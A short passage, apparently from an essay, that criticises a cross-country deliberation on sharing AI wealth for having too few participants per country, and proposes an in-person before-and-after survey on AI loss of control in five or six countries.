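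Surveys that cover many countries also provide less detail. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which covers the eighth round, reports on a discussion among 1,041 people from 64 countries about how to share the wealth AI creates. That averages 16 people per country, too few to draw conclusions about a single country such as Kenya or Peru. The published results also give totals without showing how anyone's view changed during the discussion. A better test of whether informed people outside the West agree with safety advocates would recruit a few hundred people face to face in each of five or six countries and ask them about loss of control before and after they had heard both sides.
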